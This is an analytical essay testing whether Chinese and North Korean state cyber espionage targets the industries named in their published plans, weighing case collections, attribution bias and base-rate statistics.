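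Hickey did not list the eight sectors. When The Washington Times (2020) repeated the claim nine months later, it named six: information technology, robotics, aerospace, maritime equipment, power transmission and agricultural machinery. The Washington Times (2019) counted only ten trade secret cases against Chinese nationals and entities in the year to October 2019 and three in the year before that, so for some of the eight sectors the claim probably rests on a single case.

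The department also counted charges rather than convictions. Demers (2018), in *Economic Espionage by the People's Republic of China*, announced the charges over Micron's memory chips. The Taiwanese company in that case, UMC, pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020, but in February 2024 a federal judge acquitted its Chinese state-owned partner, Fujian Jinhua, of economic espionage. The case is still good evidence that someone stole a technology soon after Beijing made it a priority, but weaker evidence that Beijing arranged the theft.

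Hickey conceded that prosecutors could not prove that the state had directed the theft in other cases, such as Sinovel's acquisition of wind turbine software and the theft of genetically modified rice seeds for a Chinese crop institute. He held the Chinese government responsible anyway, partly because the thefts were "in perfect consonance" with its economic policy. That may be fair as a political judgement, but it uses the match with the plan as proof of the state's involvement, so the same cases can't independently show that the state steals according to its plan.

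Prosecutors' priorities also affect the count. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to focus its resources on Chinese espionage. A senior official told The Washington Times that the department had needed to start with China's industrial policy and work out what behaviour it encouraged. Investigators who begin with the plan's sectors will probably find more theft there than elsewhere.

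Hickey's speech also gives an example of hacking that went far beyond the plan. He said APT10, a group whose members worked in association with the Ministry of State Security, targeted aviation, satellites, factory automation and biotechnology, all of which fit Made in China 2025. He also listed banking, packaging, consulting, mining, and oil and gas among its targets.

### Counting from the victims

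Nicholas Eftimiades, a former analyst at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, has come closest to giving the more useful figure. He described his method in a November 2019 briefing to foreign journalists in New York, which a blog reprinted as China Watch Canada's *Implications of Chinese Intellectual Property Violations on Developing Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2019). He compared what was stolen in about 475 cases he had collected with the technologies listed in two Chinese documents, Made in China 2025 and a roadmap for space science and technology to 2050. He reported "extraordinary bunching" around the two lists but gave no percentage.

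According to Nicholas Eftimiades's book *Chinese Espionage: Operations and Tactics*, as quoted in Grey Dynamics' *Made in China*, "more than half" of China's economic espionage worldwide targets collection objectives that coincide with Made in China 2025. His collection of cases had grown to 855 by February 2025, with the Ministry of State Security responsible for half and the army for almost 30 per cent, according to Probe International's *Inside the PRC Intelligence Machine Working on U.S. Soil* (2025).

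The "more than half" figure leaves room for nearly half of economic espionage to fall outside the plan's ten sectors, even though those sectors are very broad. It also covers only economic espionage, while Eftimiades's 475 cases included traditional spying on governments, covert work for the Chinese state and illegal exports as well. About half of the 475 cases concerned military technology. Aircraft and warships fit the plan's aviation and shipbuilding sectors, but an industrial plan may leave out other technology the military needs.

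The figure also depends on how Eftimiades sorted his cases. Fedasiuk's researchers often disagreed when they sorted technology projects into the same ten sectors. Another analyst sorting the same cases could easily get 45 or 65 per cent.

In the same briefing, Eftimiades gave reasons to doubt that the thieves were given targets from a central list. Their methods ranged from highly professional to amateurish, even within the Ministry of State Security, and the thefts did not look well coordinated to him. The thieves wanted business deals, cash or academic posts in China. Many were in their fifties and planning to go home, a pattern he nicknamed the "retirement program". Demers took a similar view. In testimony reported by NPR (WJCT, *In China's Push For High-Tech, Hackers Target Cutting-Edge U.S. Firms*), he called the plan "guidance" to Chinese companies and people on what the country wanted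 to be best at. If ambitious people mainly use the plan to judge what will sell, thefts could cluster in its sectors even if few were ordered.

### The CSIS survey and a newer collection

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has published a list of 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. CSIS sorted the cases by the kind of information sought and did not compare them with any plan. Among the cases where it could identify the culprit and the purpose, 54 per cent were attempts to get commercial technology, 29 per cent military technology, and 17 per cent information about civilian agencies or politicians. No industrial plan could have predicted the cases in the last group.

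Even among the commercial cases, only some fit the plans. The list includes locomotives, chip designs, and car designs from Ford and General Motors, which all fit. It also includes the software of an electronic trading platform and Coca-Cola's papers on its attempt to buy a Chinese juice company, which don't. Trade secrets from the paint maker Valspar fit only if paint counts as a new material.

CSIS calls its list incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like". The list excludes smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits in which American companies accused Chinese entities of stealing intellectual property. Many of those lawsuits presumably concern ordinary commercial products, so including them could change the proportions a good deal.

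CSIS also argues that when Xi Jinping took power in 2012 and 2013, one of his first acts was to redirect Chinese spying towards long-term national goals. This included clamping down on army units that seemed to be stealing technology and passing it to private companies for cash or favours. Most of APT1's break-ins came before that change. If CSIS is right, the plans should have become better predictors since then. Testing this would require comparing the share of victims in plan sectors before and after 2013, and none of these collections gives both figures.

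*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025), the newest academic collection, covers 164 publicly disclosed incidents involving American companies. China was the beneficiary in 80 per cent of them. The industry hit most often was semiconductors, which appear in several of China's plans. But the collection does not settle whether Chinese intrusions hit the sectors named in the plans, because Kao and Tadepalli deliberately included stolen business information as well as technology. In one case, an employee of Orbit Irrigation, which makes sprinklers, gave its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit.

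### Ministries, lawyers and banks

Broader hacking databases match the plans less closely than the collections of trade secret cases do. MERICS analysed the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a global database compiled by an independent research consortium. It records 240 attacks from China between 2005 and 2023, more than from any other country. State institutions were the largest group of targets, at 32 per cent, though the true share could be lower because companies may be better than governments at keeping break-ins quiet. Still, hackers target ministries for what officials know, regardless of what Beijing wants to manufacture.

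MERICS nevertheless concluded that Chinese hacking closely follows the government's priorities, and advised European governments to study those priorities to identify likely targets. Part of its evidence is mistaken. It cites the 2021 US charges over a hacking campaign run from the island province of Hainan, and says that Mandiant attributed the campaign to Unit 61398 and found that the targeted industries were in line with the five-year plan. Mandiant's finding dates from 2013 and was about Unit 61398, an army unit in Shanghai, while the Hainan hackers worked for the Ministry of State Security. In effect, the 2013 count has been used twice, once for the unrelated Hainan case.

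The security firm CrowdStrike saw Chinese groups targeting nearly all of the 39 industry sectors it tracks in 2022. That is consistent with CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers calling the 12th plan a road map, because groups that target nearly every sector will also target those in the plan. The Daily Upside's *Combating Cyber Espionage Requires Enterprises to Keep Their Eyes on the Endgame* reports that CrowdStrike's 2025 report put the rise in Chinese cyber-espionage in 2024 at 150 per cent, with incidents up by as much as 300 per cent in sectors such as finance, media and manufacturing. Made in China 2025 covers manufacturing but not finance or media, so a forecast based on it would have missed part of this growth.

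Intruders may take information unrelated to a plan even when the victim is in a sector it names. Tromblay recounts that the officers of Unit 61398 charged in 2014 had taken business information from the solar panel maker SolarWorld, including its correspondence with lawyers about a trade case against Chinese manufacturers. Solar power is in China's plans, so SolarWorld counts as a match, but the hackers wanted to know how the company would argue in court. In a separate campaign that began in 2008, intruders took information on bids and possible drilling sites from American oil companies.

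Other victims held information about people. CSIS lists the theft of data on about 78.8 million people from the health insurer Anthem, and a spying network discovered in 2009 that reached institutions in 103 countries and the Dalai Lama's computers. The hackers who broke into Google in 2010 wanted both its technology and the email accounts of activists, so classifying Google only under information technology would miss one of their two motives.

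Detected Chinese hacking fell after the release of Made in China 2025 in May 2015, when it should have risen if plans drove hacking. Tromblay reports that the security firm FireEye counted 60 network compromises by Chinese-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by mid-2016. In September 2015, Xi had agreed with President Obama that neither government would support hacking for commercial advantage. CSIS found that the decline had reversed within a year of the agreement, while Eftimiades put the pause at about seven months and saw no fall in economic espionage by other means. The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Still, the agreement seems to have affected Chinese hacking more than the new plan did, at least for a while.

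### 5G designs or phone calls?

There is some support for The Strategist's claim that hackers targeted telecoms providers for 5G technology because the 13th plan had promoted it. In March 2021 the security firm McAfee described a campaign in which hackers used a fake Huawei careers website to infect the computers of people in the telecoms industry. McAfee believed, with moderate confidence, that the aim was to steal information about 5G, but it thought the likely motive was the decision of several governments to ban Chinese equipment from their 5G networks. That would make the campaign more a reaction to other governments' policies at the end of the plan period than an attempt to meet a goal set in 2016. China also had 5G technology of its own, since Huawei was already one of the world's leading makers of 5G equipment.

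The reported intrusion at Ericsson supports the 5G claim better than break-ins at telephone companies do. Telephone companies run networks and have records of who called whom, but the equipment designs mostly belong to the few companies that make the equipment, such as Ericsson and Nokia. A spy who wanted to build 5G equipment would therefore do better to break into one of those manufacturers. Reuters reported in 2019 that APT10 had reached Ericsson through one of its technology suppliers.

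The hackers who broke into telephone companies during the 13th plan often seemed to want call records and text messages. In June 2019 the security firm Cybereason described a campaign against telecoms providers around the world that it linked to China. The intruders had collected the call records of about 20 specific people, which showed whom they spoke to and where they were. That October FireEye described malware that a Chinese group had placed on a telecoms company's text-message servers. The malware saved messages to or from chosen phone numbers, and messages containing words of interest to Chinese intelligence, including the names of political leaders.

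The later campaigns leave less doubt. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telecoms companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them involved in government or politics. They had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance. Security firms call the group Salt Typhoon.

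In August 2025, agencies from the United States and twelve allied countries published a joint warning that data stolen in the same activity could help Chinese intelligence services identify and track people's communications and movements around the world. The hackers had also broken into transport companies and into hotels, whose records are useful for following a person but not for designing a mobile network.

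A chart of victims by industry would still list all these intrusions under telecoms, and the analyst would probably attribute them to the plan's "next-generation information technology". The 5G precedent therefore shows that some hackers attacked a sector in the plan, but gathering political intelligence better explains most of the documented break-ins at telephone companies.

### The record since 2025

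Recent government statements describe Chinese espionage both inside and outside the sectors named in the plans. Small Wars Journal notes that in May 2025 NATO declared its solidarity with the Czech Republic, whose government had found hackers linked to the Chinese state in an unclassified network of its foreign ministry. Centrum Balticum's *BSR Policy Briefing 1/2026* (2026), which draws on reports by Sweden's security service, describes Chinese espionage as focused on industries that support China's development, such as microelectronics, AI and quantum technology. All three are prominent in the current plans. But security services also read China's plans, so the briefing's list may partly reflect them, and the briefing does not show how much of the list comes from intrusions that Sweden has investigated.

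In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man, Xu Zewei, at the request of the United States. Tromblay describes him as an employee of a Shanghai company who took instructions from the local branch of the Ministry of State Security. US prosecutors accuse him of hacking American universities and virologists in 2020 to obtain research on Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. The alleged instructions would make the universities priority targets. The case would also count as a match, because biopharma is one of the ten sectors of Made in China 2025, although the State Council wrote that plan more than four years before Covid-19 emerged.

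## Is the match closer than chance would give?

According to The Strategist, the consistency between China's declared priorities and the hacking that followed "suggests more than coincidence". Judging that requires a base rate, the share of matches to expect if hackers chose their targets without regard to those priorities. Analysts usually quote counts without one. Eftimiades estimates that "more than half" of Chinese economic espionage falls within Made in China 2025. That share would be far above chance if the plan's sectors held a tenth of the world's worthwhile targets, but close to chance if they held half.

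Suppose hackers pick 100 victims at random from the companies worth hacking, and 70 per cent of those companies are in a plan's sectors. On average, 70 of the victims will be in those sectors. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count typically strays from its average, is the square root of 100 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 4.6. A count of 75 matches would therefore be only about one standard deviation above the average, and random choice would give 75 or more about one time in six.

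If the list covered only 10 per cent of the companies, 30 matches would be much stronger evidence than 75 matches on the broader list. Hackers choosing targets at random would get about 10 matches, with a standard deviation of 3, so 30 would be nearly seven standard deviations above the average. Chance would produce a result that high less than once in ten million tries.

Both calculations assume that hackers choose each victim independently, but hackers often attack several similar companies in one campaign. If the 100 intrusions came from 25 campaigns, each against four companies in the same sector, both standard deviations would double. The 75 matches would then be even weaker evidence, but the 30 matches would still be more than three standard deviations above the average.

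Jensen (2023) told Congress that China had been associated with 90 cyber espionage campaigns since 2000, each hitting several businesses in industries that overlap with Made in China 2025, and concluded that Chinese hackers "work for communist technocrats". But a campaign with several victims will usually hit some companies covered by a broad plan, even if it picks its victims at random. If the plan covers 70 per cent of companies, a campaign against five random companies will hit at least two that are covered 97 times in 100. The plan also didn't exist for the first 15 years that Jensen counted.

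### Four out of seven

Chance could also explain Mandiant's finding that APT1 had hit at least four of the seven strategic industries in the 12th plan, because a group with enough victims will hit nearly every broad sector, whatever its orders. Suppose a sector holds 5 per cent of all possible victims. The chance that one random victim lies outside it is 0.95, so the chance that 141 independent random victims, as many as APT1 had, all lie outside it is 0.95 to the power 141, or about 1 in 1,400.

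Smaller sectors are easier to miss. A group choosing its 141 victims at random would miss a sector with 1 per cent of the possible victims about a quarter of the time. If the 141 victims came from 35 campaigns, each confined to one sector, the group would miss a 5 per cent sector about one time in six. Even so, hackers who had never read the plan would probably have hit most of its industries if those industries were reasonably large. We therefore can't tell from a match of four in seven whether the group followed the plan or ignored it. A real test would compare the share of APT1's victims in the seven industries with the share of comparable companies in them.

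### Attribution by motive

Counts of Chinese hacking are also unreliable when analysts have used the plan to decide whom to blame.

Mandiant ended its report with a table of parallels between APT1 and Unit 61398. Under "mission", it listed APT1's targeting of the 12th plan's strategic industries. For the army unit, it listed only operations against English-speaking targets, and gave no evidence there that the unit's orders came from the plan. An analyst with fewer technical clues than Mandiant might rely on the plan much more.

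A modest amount of this bias can create a false result. Suppose Chinese hackers choose victims at random, so that 70 of their 100 victims are in plan sectors. Suppose also that the technical evidence is ambiguous, and analysts blame China for 90 per cent of the break-ins inside the plan, where the motive seems obvious, but only half of those outside it. They will attribute 63 cases inside the plan and 15 outside to China, so 81 per cent of the known Chinese cases will match. That is about two standard deviations above the true 70 per cent, and many researchers would accept it as a finding.

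MERICS tried to avoid the problem by including only hacks that several security firms had attributed to China, or that a democratic government had attributed to China and explained why. This rule is sensible, but it helps only if those firms and governments had not considered motive themselves. MERICS also relied on motive in its own argument. It noted that a group called RedAlpha had targeted the carmaker Daimler a day after the company cut its profit forecast because of US-China tensions, and counted such timing as support for the view that the hacking was state-affiliated.

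### Customers and prosecutors

Security firms publish much of what outsiders know about state hacking, but their reports aren't a random sample of attacks. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 629 public reports by commercial firms from 2009 to 2018, along with 71 by independent research centres. They argue that the commercial reports are mainly marketing. A firm gains most from describing an unusual technique, used by a notorious group, against the kind of victim that might buy protection. Charities, activists and journalists usually can't afford that protection. Only 13 per cent of the commercial reports discussed a threat to civil society, and 4 per cent made it their main subject.

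That figure alone doesn't prove a bias, because hackers may have little interest in activists. Better evidence comes from APT28, a group that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. In one of its email campaigns, civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets, almost as many as governments. A security firm that counted the targets of a similar campaign put the share at 36 per cent. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society.

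If security firms treat Chinese groups in the same way, their reports will exaggerate the match with industrial plans, because no industrial plan lists dissidents. Suppose half of a group's targets are in plan sectors and a fifth are in civil society. Reports that left out civil society would show 50 of every 80 targets in plan sectors, or about 63%. The bias could also hide some matches. A small maker of specialised sensors may fit a plan's priorities exactly, but it is unlikely to be a major customer of a security firm, so the reports may omit attacks on it.

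Academic collections inherit these gaps. Maschmeyer and colleagues cite earlier work that Jensen co-wrote on Russia as an example of research built on commercial reports. Kao and Tadepalli also left out break-ins where the thieves took only customer data, reasonably, because they were studying damage to a company's competitive position. Their cases therefore can't show how often Chinese hackers prefer personal records to technology.

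Prosecutors who use China's industrial policy to decide where to look also skew the count of known cases towards technologies in the plan. The US Department of Justice cites a 2018 White House report on how China tries to acquire foreign technology through industrial policy in a document that discusses the department's trade secret theft cases. Suppose half of all thefts involve technologies in the plan, and investigators detect 30 per cent of those thefts but only 20 per cent of the rest. Then 60 per cent of the known cases will involve technologies in the plan.

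Prosecutors' attention has also changed over time. People of Chinese descent were 17 per cent of the defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2008 and 52 per cent from 2009 to 2015, according to figures that Kao and Tadepalli cite. China's 12th plan took effect in 2011, so a comparison of prosecutions before and after it would show a surge in Chinese cases that might result more from prosecutors' changing attention than from the plan.

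### A fair test

Economists have already done part of the work that a proper test would need. *How Do U.S. Firms Withstand Foreign Industrial Policies?* (Cen, Fos and Jiang, 2024) records which manufacturing industries each of China's 10th to 13th five-year plans encouraged. It compares American factories in those industries with American factories in industries the plan had not explicitly encouraged, before and after each plan took effect. According to the South China Morning Post, American factories lost about 5 per cent of their jobs and 6 per cent of their investment when Beijing backed their industry.

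A researcher could keep this design but count intrusions instead of jobs, comparing the change in the industries a plan names with the change in the others. Suppose yearly intrusions rise from 40 to 60 in the named industries and from 40 to 55 in the others. Of the 20 additional intrusions in the named industries, 15 would probably have happened anyway, because hacking was increasing everywhere, so the plan can account for only about five.

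The coding would need two changes. In their stricter definition, Cen and colleagues count an industry as affected only if the plan encouraged it and its government subsidies then rose by more than the median over the next five years. That suits a study of industrial policy's effects, but a defender who reads the plan on the day it comes out can't know which industries will get the money, so a test of the forecast should use only the text of the plan. The coding would also have to cover more than manufacturing, since the plans name software and cloud computing too.

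Whoever codes the plans should not know which industries thieves have hit, because that knowledge could lead them to count stolen paint as a "new material". The industries should also be narrow, because the choice of grouping can change the result. Kao and Tadepalli found that in more than half of their cases the victim was one of the three largest listed companies in its narrowly defined industry. When they used broader industry groups, the victims were spread much more evenly between large and small companies.

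That finding is also a reason to account for size and research spending. Plans tend to name industries with large, inventive companies, and spies might go after such companies even if no plan existed. The test should therefore compare named industries with unnamed ones of similar size and research spending. Nearby industries may be suitable, since Kao and Tadepalli found no significant difference between targeted industries and their close neighbours in how concentrated they were or how often the leading company changed.

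Dating cases by their public announcement would also assign many thefts to the wrong plan. In the same collection, the median gap between the start of an espionage case and its announcement was 2.2 years, and the average was more than three. The start can be hard to establish too. Mandiant warned that many of its first dates for APT1 were probably too late because electronic evidence disappears. The group stayed in one network for at least four years and ten months, almost the length of a whole plan. Mandiant also found more victims each year, but acknowledged that this might only reflect its own growth and its customers' greater awareness.

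With reliable dates, the researcher could check whether intrusions in the named industries were already rising faster than elsewhere before the plan was published. If they were, the plan did not start the increase. Perhaps the same need produced both, as it probably did with GE's engine fan. A defender could still use such a plan as a guide to what the state wants, but a list of recent victims would have given an earlier warning. Cen and colleagues made a similar check for American industry and found that before the year of a plan, share prices had not reacted and job advertisements had not slowed.

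Finally, the researcher should drop every case that investigators attributed to China partly because of what the thieves took. This would be tedious, since investigators often don't fully explain their reasoning. Where the basis for an attribution is unclear, the researcher could run the test with and without that case.

### What else happened in 2015?

Even a careful comparison would struggle to isolate the effect of the best-known plans, because other changes at about the same time could also have affected whom China spied on. Made in China 2025 came out in May 2015, and the 13th five-year plan took effect the following year. Xi and Obama reached an agreement on commercial hacking in September 2015. China also reorganised its armed forces, combining the military's space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units in a new Strategic Support Force. According to MERICS, the army moved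 towards preparing for combat, while the Ministry of State Security directed a growing network of contractors in companies and universities.

Each of these changes could raise or lower the number of detected intrusions, regardless of which industries the plans named. If hackers obeyed the agreement, thefts should have fallen across commercial industries, including the ones the plans had just named. If the hacking passed to contractors who hid it better, detected thefts would also have fallen, even if actual thefts did not. MERICS considers it unclear how much of the decline came from China keeping the agreement and how much from a change in its methods. It reports that Chinese hacking has increased considerably in volume and sophistication since 2016.

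FireEye's count of Chinese break-ins had dropped sharply by mid-2016. Yet that July the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, a Washington think tank, warned that the 2016 to 2020 plan relied heavily on digital theft despite the agreement, according to SC Magazine. Both could be right if the remaining thefts were concentrated in the plan's industries, but we can't tell which industries were hit from a total count of breaches.

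Comparing named with unnamed industries removes only changes that affected both equally, and the agreement may have affected them differently. It was about commercial advantage, so spies could still argue that stealing designs for aircraft, which are in the plans, was a matter of national security. If thefts from aerospace companies continued while those from makers of consumer goods fell, the plans would seem to have attracted hackers to aerospace, even though the agreement caused the difference.

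A researcher could reduce the problem by leaving out 2015 to 2017, or by looking at industries that entered or left a plan in other years. They could also look at theft by employees, because the agreement covered only hacking. If those cases also shifted towards newly named industries after 2015, the agreement would be a less likely explanation.

The other plans have complications too. The 12th plan came while prosecutors were bringing more China-related cases and Mandiant was finding more victims. The 14th began in 2021, during the US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ended in February 2022. A result that held across several plans would be more convincing than one from 2015 alone.

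### The nearest thing to a test

No published study appears to compare espionage in the industries a Chinese plan named with espionage in those it left out. Akoto (2024), in *Who spies on whom?*, tested which pairs of countries have the most economic espionage between them, which is a different question.

Kao and Tadepalli come closest to answering this because they give a base rate, though it is for dual-use industries (those whose products have both civilian and military uses) rather than for industries named in a plan. Of the industries that spies targeted, 88 per cent were dual-use, compared with 47 per cent of all industries. Those figures imply that a dual-use industry was about eight times as likely to be targeted as any other.

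This is good evidence that the known cases are not spread at random, but it doesn't show that the plans explain the pattern. The comparison doesn't adjust for an industry's size or research spending, and it counts each industry once, however often spies targeted it. Prosecutors also have reasons to care more about technology with military uses, and about a fifth of the cases did not involve China. Kao and Tadepalli say that undetected espionage may look very different.

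Their list of the 17 industries that spies targeted more than once also shows how much depends on the sorting. It contains 56 incidents. Here is one way to set them against the ten sectors of Made in China 2025:

| Fit with the plan | Industries (times targeted) | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Semiconductors (10); pharmaceuticals (4); navigation and guidance (4); broadcasting and communications equipment (3); programming and data processing (3); aircraft (2); aircraft engines (2); electromedical equipment (2); mobile communications (2) | 57% |
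| Arguable | Plastics and synthetic materials (6); paints (5); cars (3); industrial organic chemicals (2) | 29% |
| None | Crops (2); oil and gas extraction (2); oil refining (2); soft drinks (2) | 14% |

An analyst could report a match of 57 per cent or 86 per cent from the same list. Neither figure can be compared with chance without knowing what share of comparable companies belong to those industries. The paint cases also show why an analyst should read the files before sorting them. In the Valspar case, the employee who downloaded the secrets had accepted a job at the Shanghai office of Nippon Paint, a Japanese company, so even a perfect fit with the plan would be little evidence of Beijing's involvement.

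A proper test might also find nothing because there are too few cases. Kao and Tadepalli attribute 129 incidents to China over about three decades. Suppose that half of them came before a plan and half after, and that the industries named in the plan made up 50 per cent of the earlier half. By the usual statistical standards, that share would have to rise to about 74 per cent for a researcher to have a good chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent would require nearly 400 cases in each period. A test could easily miss a moderate effect of the plans, so finding none would not prove that they are useless.

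Scoring old forecasts would be quicker. CrowdStrike's infographic on the 13th plan listed the parts of business sectors that Chinese hackers were most likely to target. It also showed how many Chinese groups were already known to target each sector, 28 in one case. Someone could count the later victims in the listed parts and in the parts CrowdStrike left out, allowing for how many companies each contains. The count would show that the plan had helped only if CrowdStrike's list also did better than a forecast that hackers would keep attacking the same sectors.

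## Does North Korean hacking follow the regime's announced needs?

North Korea's hackers steal weapons technology for its armed forces and money for its heavily sanctioned government. Kim Jong Un publicly names many of the weapons he wants, so outsiders can compare his list with what the hackers go after, but he publishes no similar list of financial targets.

An announcement may also become an order more directly in North Korea than in China. Most of North Korea's skilled hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence agency. One government that contributed to *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), judges that Kim probably has a direct line to the bureau, and if necessary to its hacking units, for significant operations. Eleven governments set up the MSMT in October 2024,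 after a Russian veto had ended the UN panel that previously monitored the sanctions, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Its members include the United States, South Korea and Japan, and much of its evidence comes from the governments themselves, so outsiders can't check it.

### What Kim wanted and what Andariel sought

At the party congress of January 2021, Kim described some weapons as finished and set five-year goals for others. *The 8th Congress of the Workers' Party of Korea* (Furukawa, 2021) compiles both lists from state media. Three years later, American, South Korean and British agencies published *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (FBI, 2024), an unusually detailed account of what Andariel, one of the bureau's hacking groups, had tried to steal. The table compares Kim's programmes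 with the information listed in that account and with other break-ins attributed to North Korea.

| Kim's programmes, January 2021 | What Andariel sought | Other break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered submarine; missiles launched under water | Submarines, torpedoes, underwater drones, shipbuilding | South Korean shipbuilders, 2023 |
| Smaller tactical warheads and "super-large" ones | Uranium processing and enrichment; nuclear research institutes | South Korea's atomic research institute, 2021 |
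| Solid-fuel and more accurate missiles; hypersonic gliders | Missiles and missile defence | A Russian missile maker, 2022 |
| Military reconnaissance satellite | Satellites, satellite communications, nano-satellites | Satellite technology in several countries |
| Reconnaissance drones with a range of 500 km | Unmanned aircraft | South Korean drone makers, 2023 |
| New tanks and self-propelled howitzers, reported as finished | Tanks and self-propelled howitzers | Tank technology in several countries |
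| None | Fighter aircraft, coastal combat ships | Two South Korean makers of chip equipment, by early 2024 |

Every programme on Kim's list matches something Andariel sought, but Andariel also sought radar, ammunition vehicles and simulation services. Its targets cover most of what a defence industry makes, so hackers told only to steal military technology would have sought much the same things.

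The agencies wrote that one of Andariel's main responsibilities was to satisfy collection requirements for the nuclear and defence programmes. Governments rarely say this so plainly about a hacking group. But the agencies inferred it from the kind of information the group sought, such as design drawings and bills of materials, so their statement does not independently confirm that those requirements exist.

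Kim reported a new main tank as finished in January 2021, but tank technology still made up 17 per cent of North Korea's hacking targets in the defence sector over the following years. That figure comes from a January 2024 briefing by South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS), reported in Asia Business Daily's *Daily Average of 1.62 Million Cyber Threats in Public Sector*. Aviation came first with 25 per cent, while satellites had 16 and naval vessels 11. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *North Korea's new Congress to reset arms goals* (2026) thought North Korea had made the least progress on submarines and satellites. It had put one spy satellite into orbit, in November 2023, and lost the next when its rocket exploded. If the hackers had concentrated on such gaps, naval vessels should have ranked well above tanks. The Soviet Union also used Western technology to improve tanks that were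 already good.

Kim's weapons goals do not mention chip equipment. Reuters reported in early 2024, with the NIS again as the source, that hackers had broken into at least two South Korean chip-equipment makers as North Korea tried to get round sanctions and make its own chips for weapons. An analyst would have missed these companies by reading only the list of weapons, but might have thought of them by asking which parts a satellite or missile needs and which of those North Korea can't buy. The same reasoning would have led to the 3D printing, metal casting and machining technology on Andariel's list.

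Neither method predicts which company's drawings will be stolen. The FBI and its partners describe a group that scans the internet for servers with known flaws and breaks into many organisations at once. They list more than 40 flaws the group had researched, most of them in widely used products. Once inside, the hackers run a tool that records the names, sizes and dates of the files on each drive. An order from Pyongyang may therefore determine which files the hackers keep, but a company's chance of being hacked depends heavily on whether it has updated its servers.

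Friendly relations with North Korea offer little protection. The NIS counted at least 25 countries, including Russia, whose defence industries North Korean hackers had attacked over four years. Reuters reported in 2023 that the hackers had spent at least five months of 2022 inside the computer systems of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian developer of hypersonic missiles. MSMT reports that China arrested a North Korean IT worker in 2025 for allegedly stealing Chinese military technology.

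Kim gave forecasters less information at the next congress, in February 2026. Vann Van Diepen, a former US official, writes in 38 North's *Expert Takes on North Korea’s Ninth Party Congress* (2026) that the military part of Kim's report was much less specific than in 2021. State media published only a summary, which included the line "Now our enemies don't know what we're planning and calculating." Pyongyang seems to have noticed that its adversaries read its plans, as Beijing did when it stopped talking about Made in China 2025. Kim also spoke of "new secret and special strategic weapons", according to TASS's *North Korean leader announces development of new secret weapons, anti-satellite technology*.

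But the summary does name weapons against satellites, electronic warfare systems to paralyse an enemy's command centre, and attack drones that use AI, all of which are absent from the 2024 account of Andariel. These fields allow a better test than the table above. If intrusions into companies in those fields grow faster after February 2026 than intrusions into the rest of the defence industry, Kim's announcements will have predicted a shift in targeting that the record of earlier victims did not.

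### Food, ships and drones

At the same January 2024 briefing, the NIS claimed that North Korean hackers had changed targets during 2023 as Kim's instructions changed. After he ordered officials to solve the food shortage, the hackers went after South Korean agricultural and fisheries institutions. In August and September he stressed naval power, and they attacked shipbuilders. In October he called for more drones, and they stole blueprints and other material from drone companies.

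The agency had made at least part of this link before the January briefing. In early October 2023, it blamed Kim's instructions for the attacks on shipbuilders, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea intensifying cyber attacks against S. Korean shipbuilders* (2023). Its analysts pointed to an order for medium and large warships, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jong-un Wants 'Medium-Large Warships'... North Korea Hacks Shipbuilding Industry*. Yonhap's *N. Korea attempts to use generative AI for hacking attacks* (2024), a second account of the January briefing, confirms the food and shipbuilding examples but says only that the targets varied "apparently in line with" Kim's agenda.

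Evidence this specific about timing is rare, and Kim can probably give the hacking units orders directly, which makes a quick change of targets plausible. But the evidence comes from the intelligence service of North Korea's main adversary, which gave examples rather than a monthly count of attacks by sector. Without that count, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the hackers stopped attacking farming institutions once Kim's priority had shifted to ships.

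Kim also makes demands of many industries. Suppose that in any two months he publicly calls for progress in half of the sectors his hackers might attack. Three sectors chosen without regard to his speeches would all match his demands one time in eight. If he mentioned only a fifth of the sectors, all three would match one time in 125. The NIS could also choose which three examples to present, which makes a chance match more likely. To test the claim, a researcher would need all of Kim's demands in 2023 and all of the attacks, including those that followed no speech.

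Dating the attacks is hard too. In April 2024, South Korean police announced that three North Korean groups, Lazarus, Andariel and Kimsuky, had targeted the country's defence technology. In some cases they got in through less secure subcontractors, according to the Korean National Police Agency's *경찰청･방위사업청 등 관계기관 합동 특별점검을 통해 북한의 케이(K)-방산업체 해킹 공격 규명* (2024). The Korea Times (2024) reported that the attacks had gone on for a year and a half, but the police could not establish exactly when they took place because the victims hadn't noticed them and the communication logs had expired. The police suspected that Kim had given the instructions, but without exact dates they could not have matched the attacks to a speech in a particular month.

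On 15 January 2024, Kim Jong Un formalised a policy of building modern factories in 20 cities and counties every year. That August, South Korea's spy agency, prosecutors, police and military warned that North Korean hacking attacks on construction and machinery organisations had risen sharply since the year before. They thought North Korea would use what it stole to build the factories.

Their joint warning, the Korea Cybersecurity Intelligence Community's *북한 해킹조직의 건설ᆞ기계 분야 기술절취 주의* (2024), describes two campaigns. In January Kimsuky infected the computers of local officials and builders by hiding malicious code in a security program that people had to install before logging in to a construction association's website. In April Andariel targeted construction and machinery firms by exploiting the update function of a VPN product, which gives staff secure access to their employer's network.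 The authorities believe the group then installed a second program to steal large design drawings. Both campaigns suggest an interest in specific technical files, which is one sign of a priority target.

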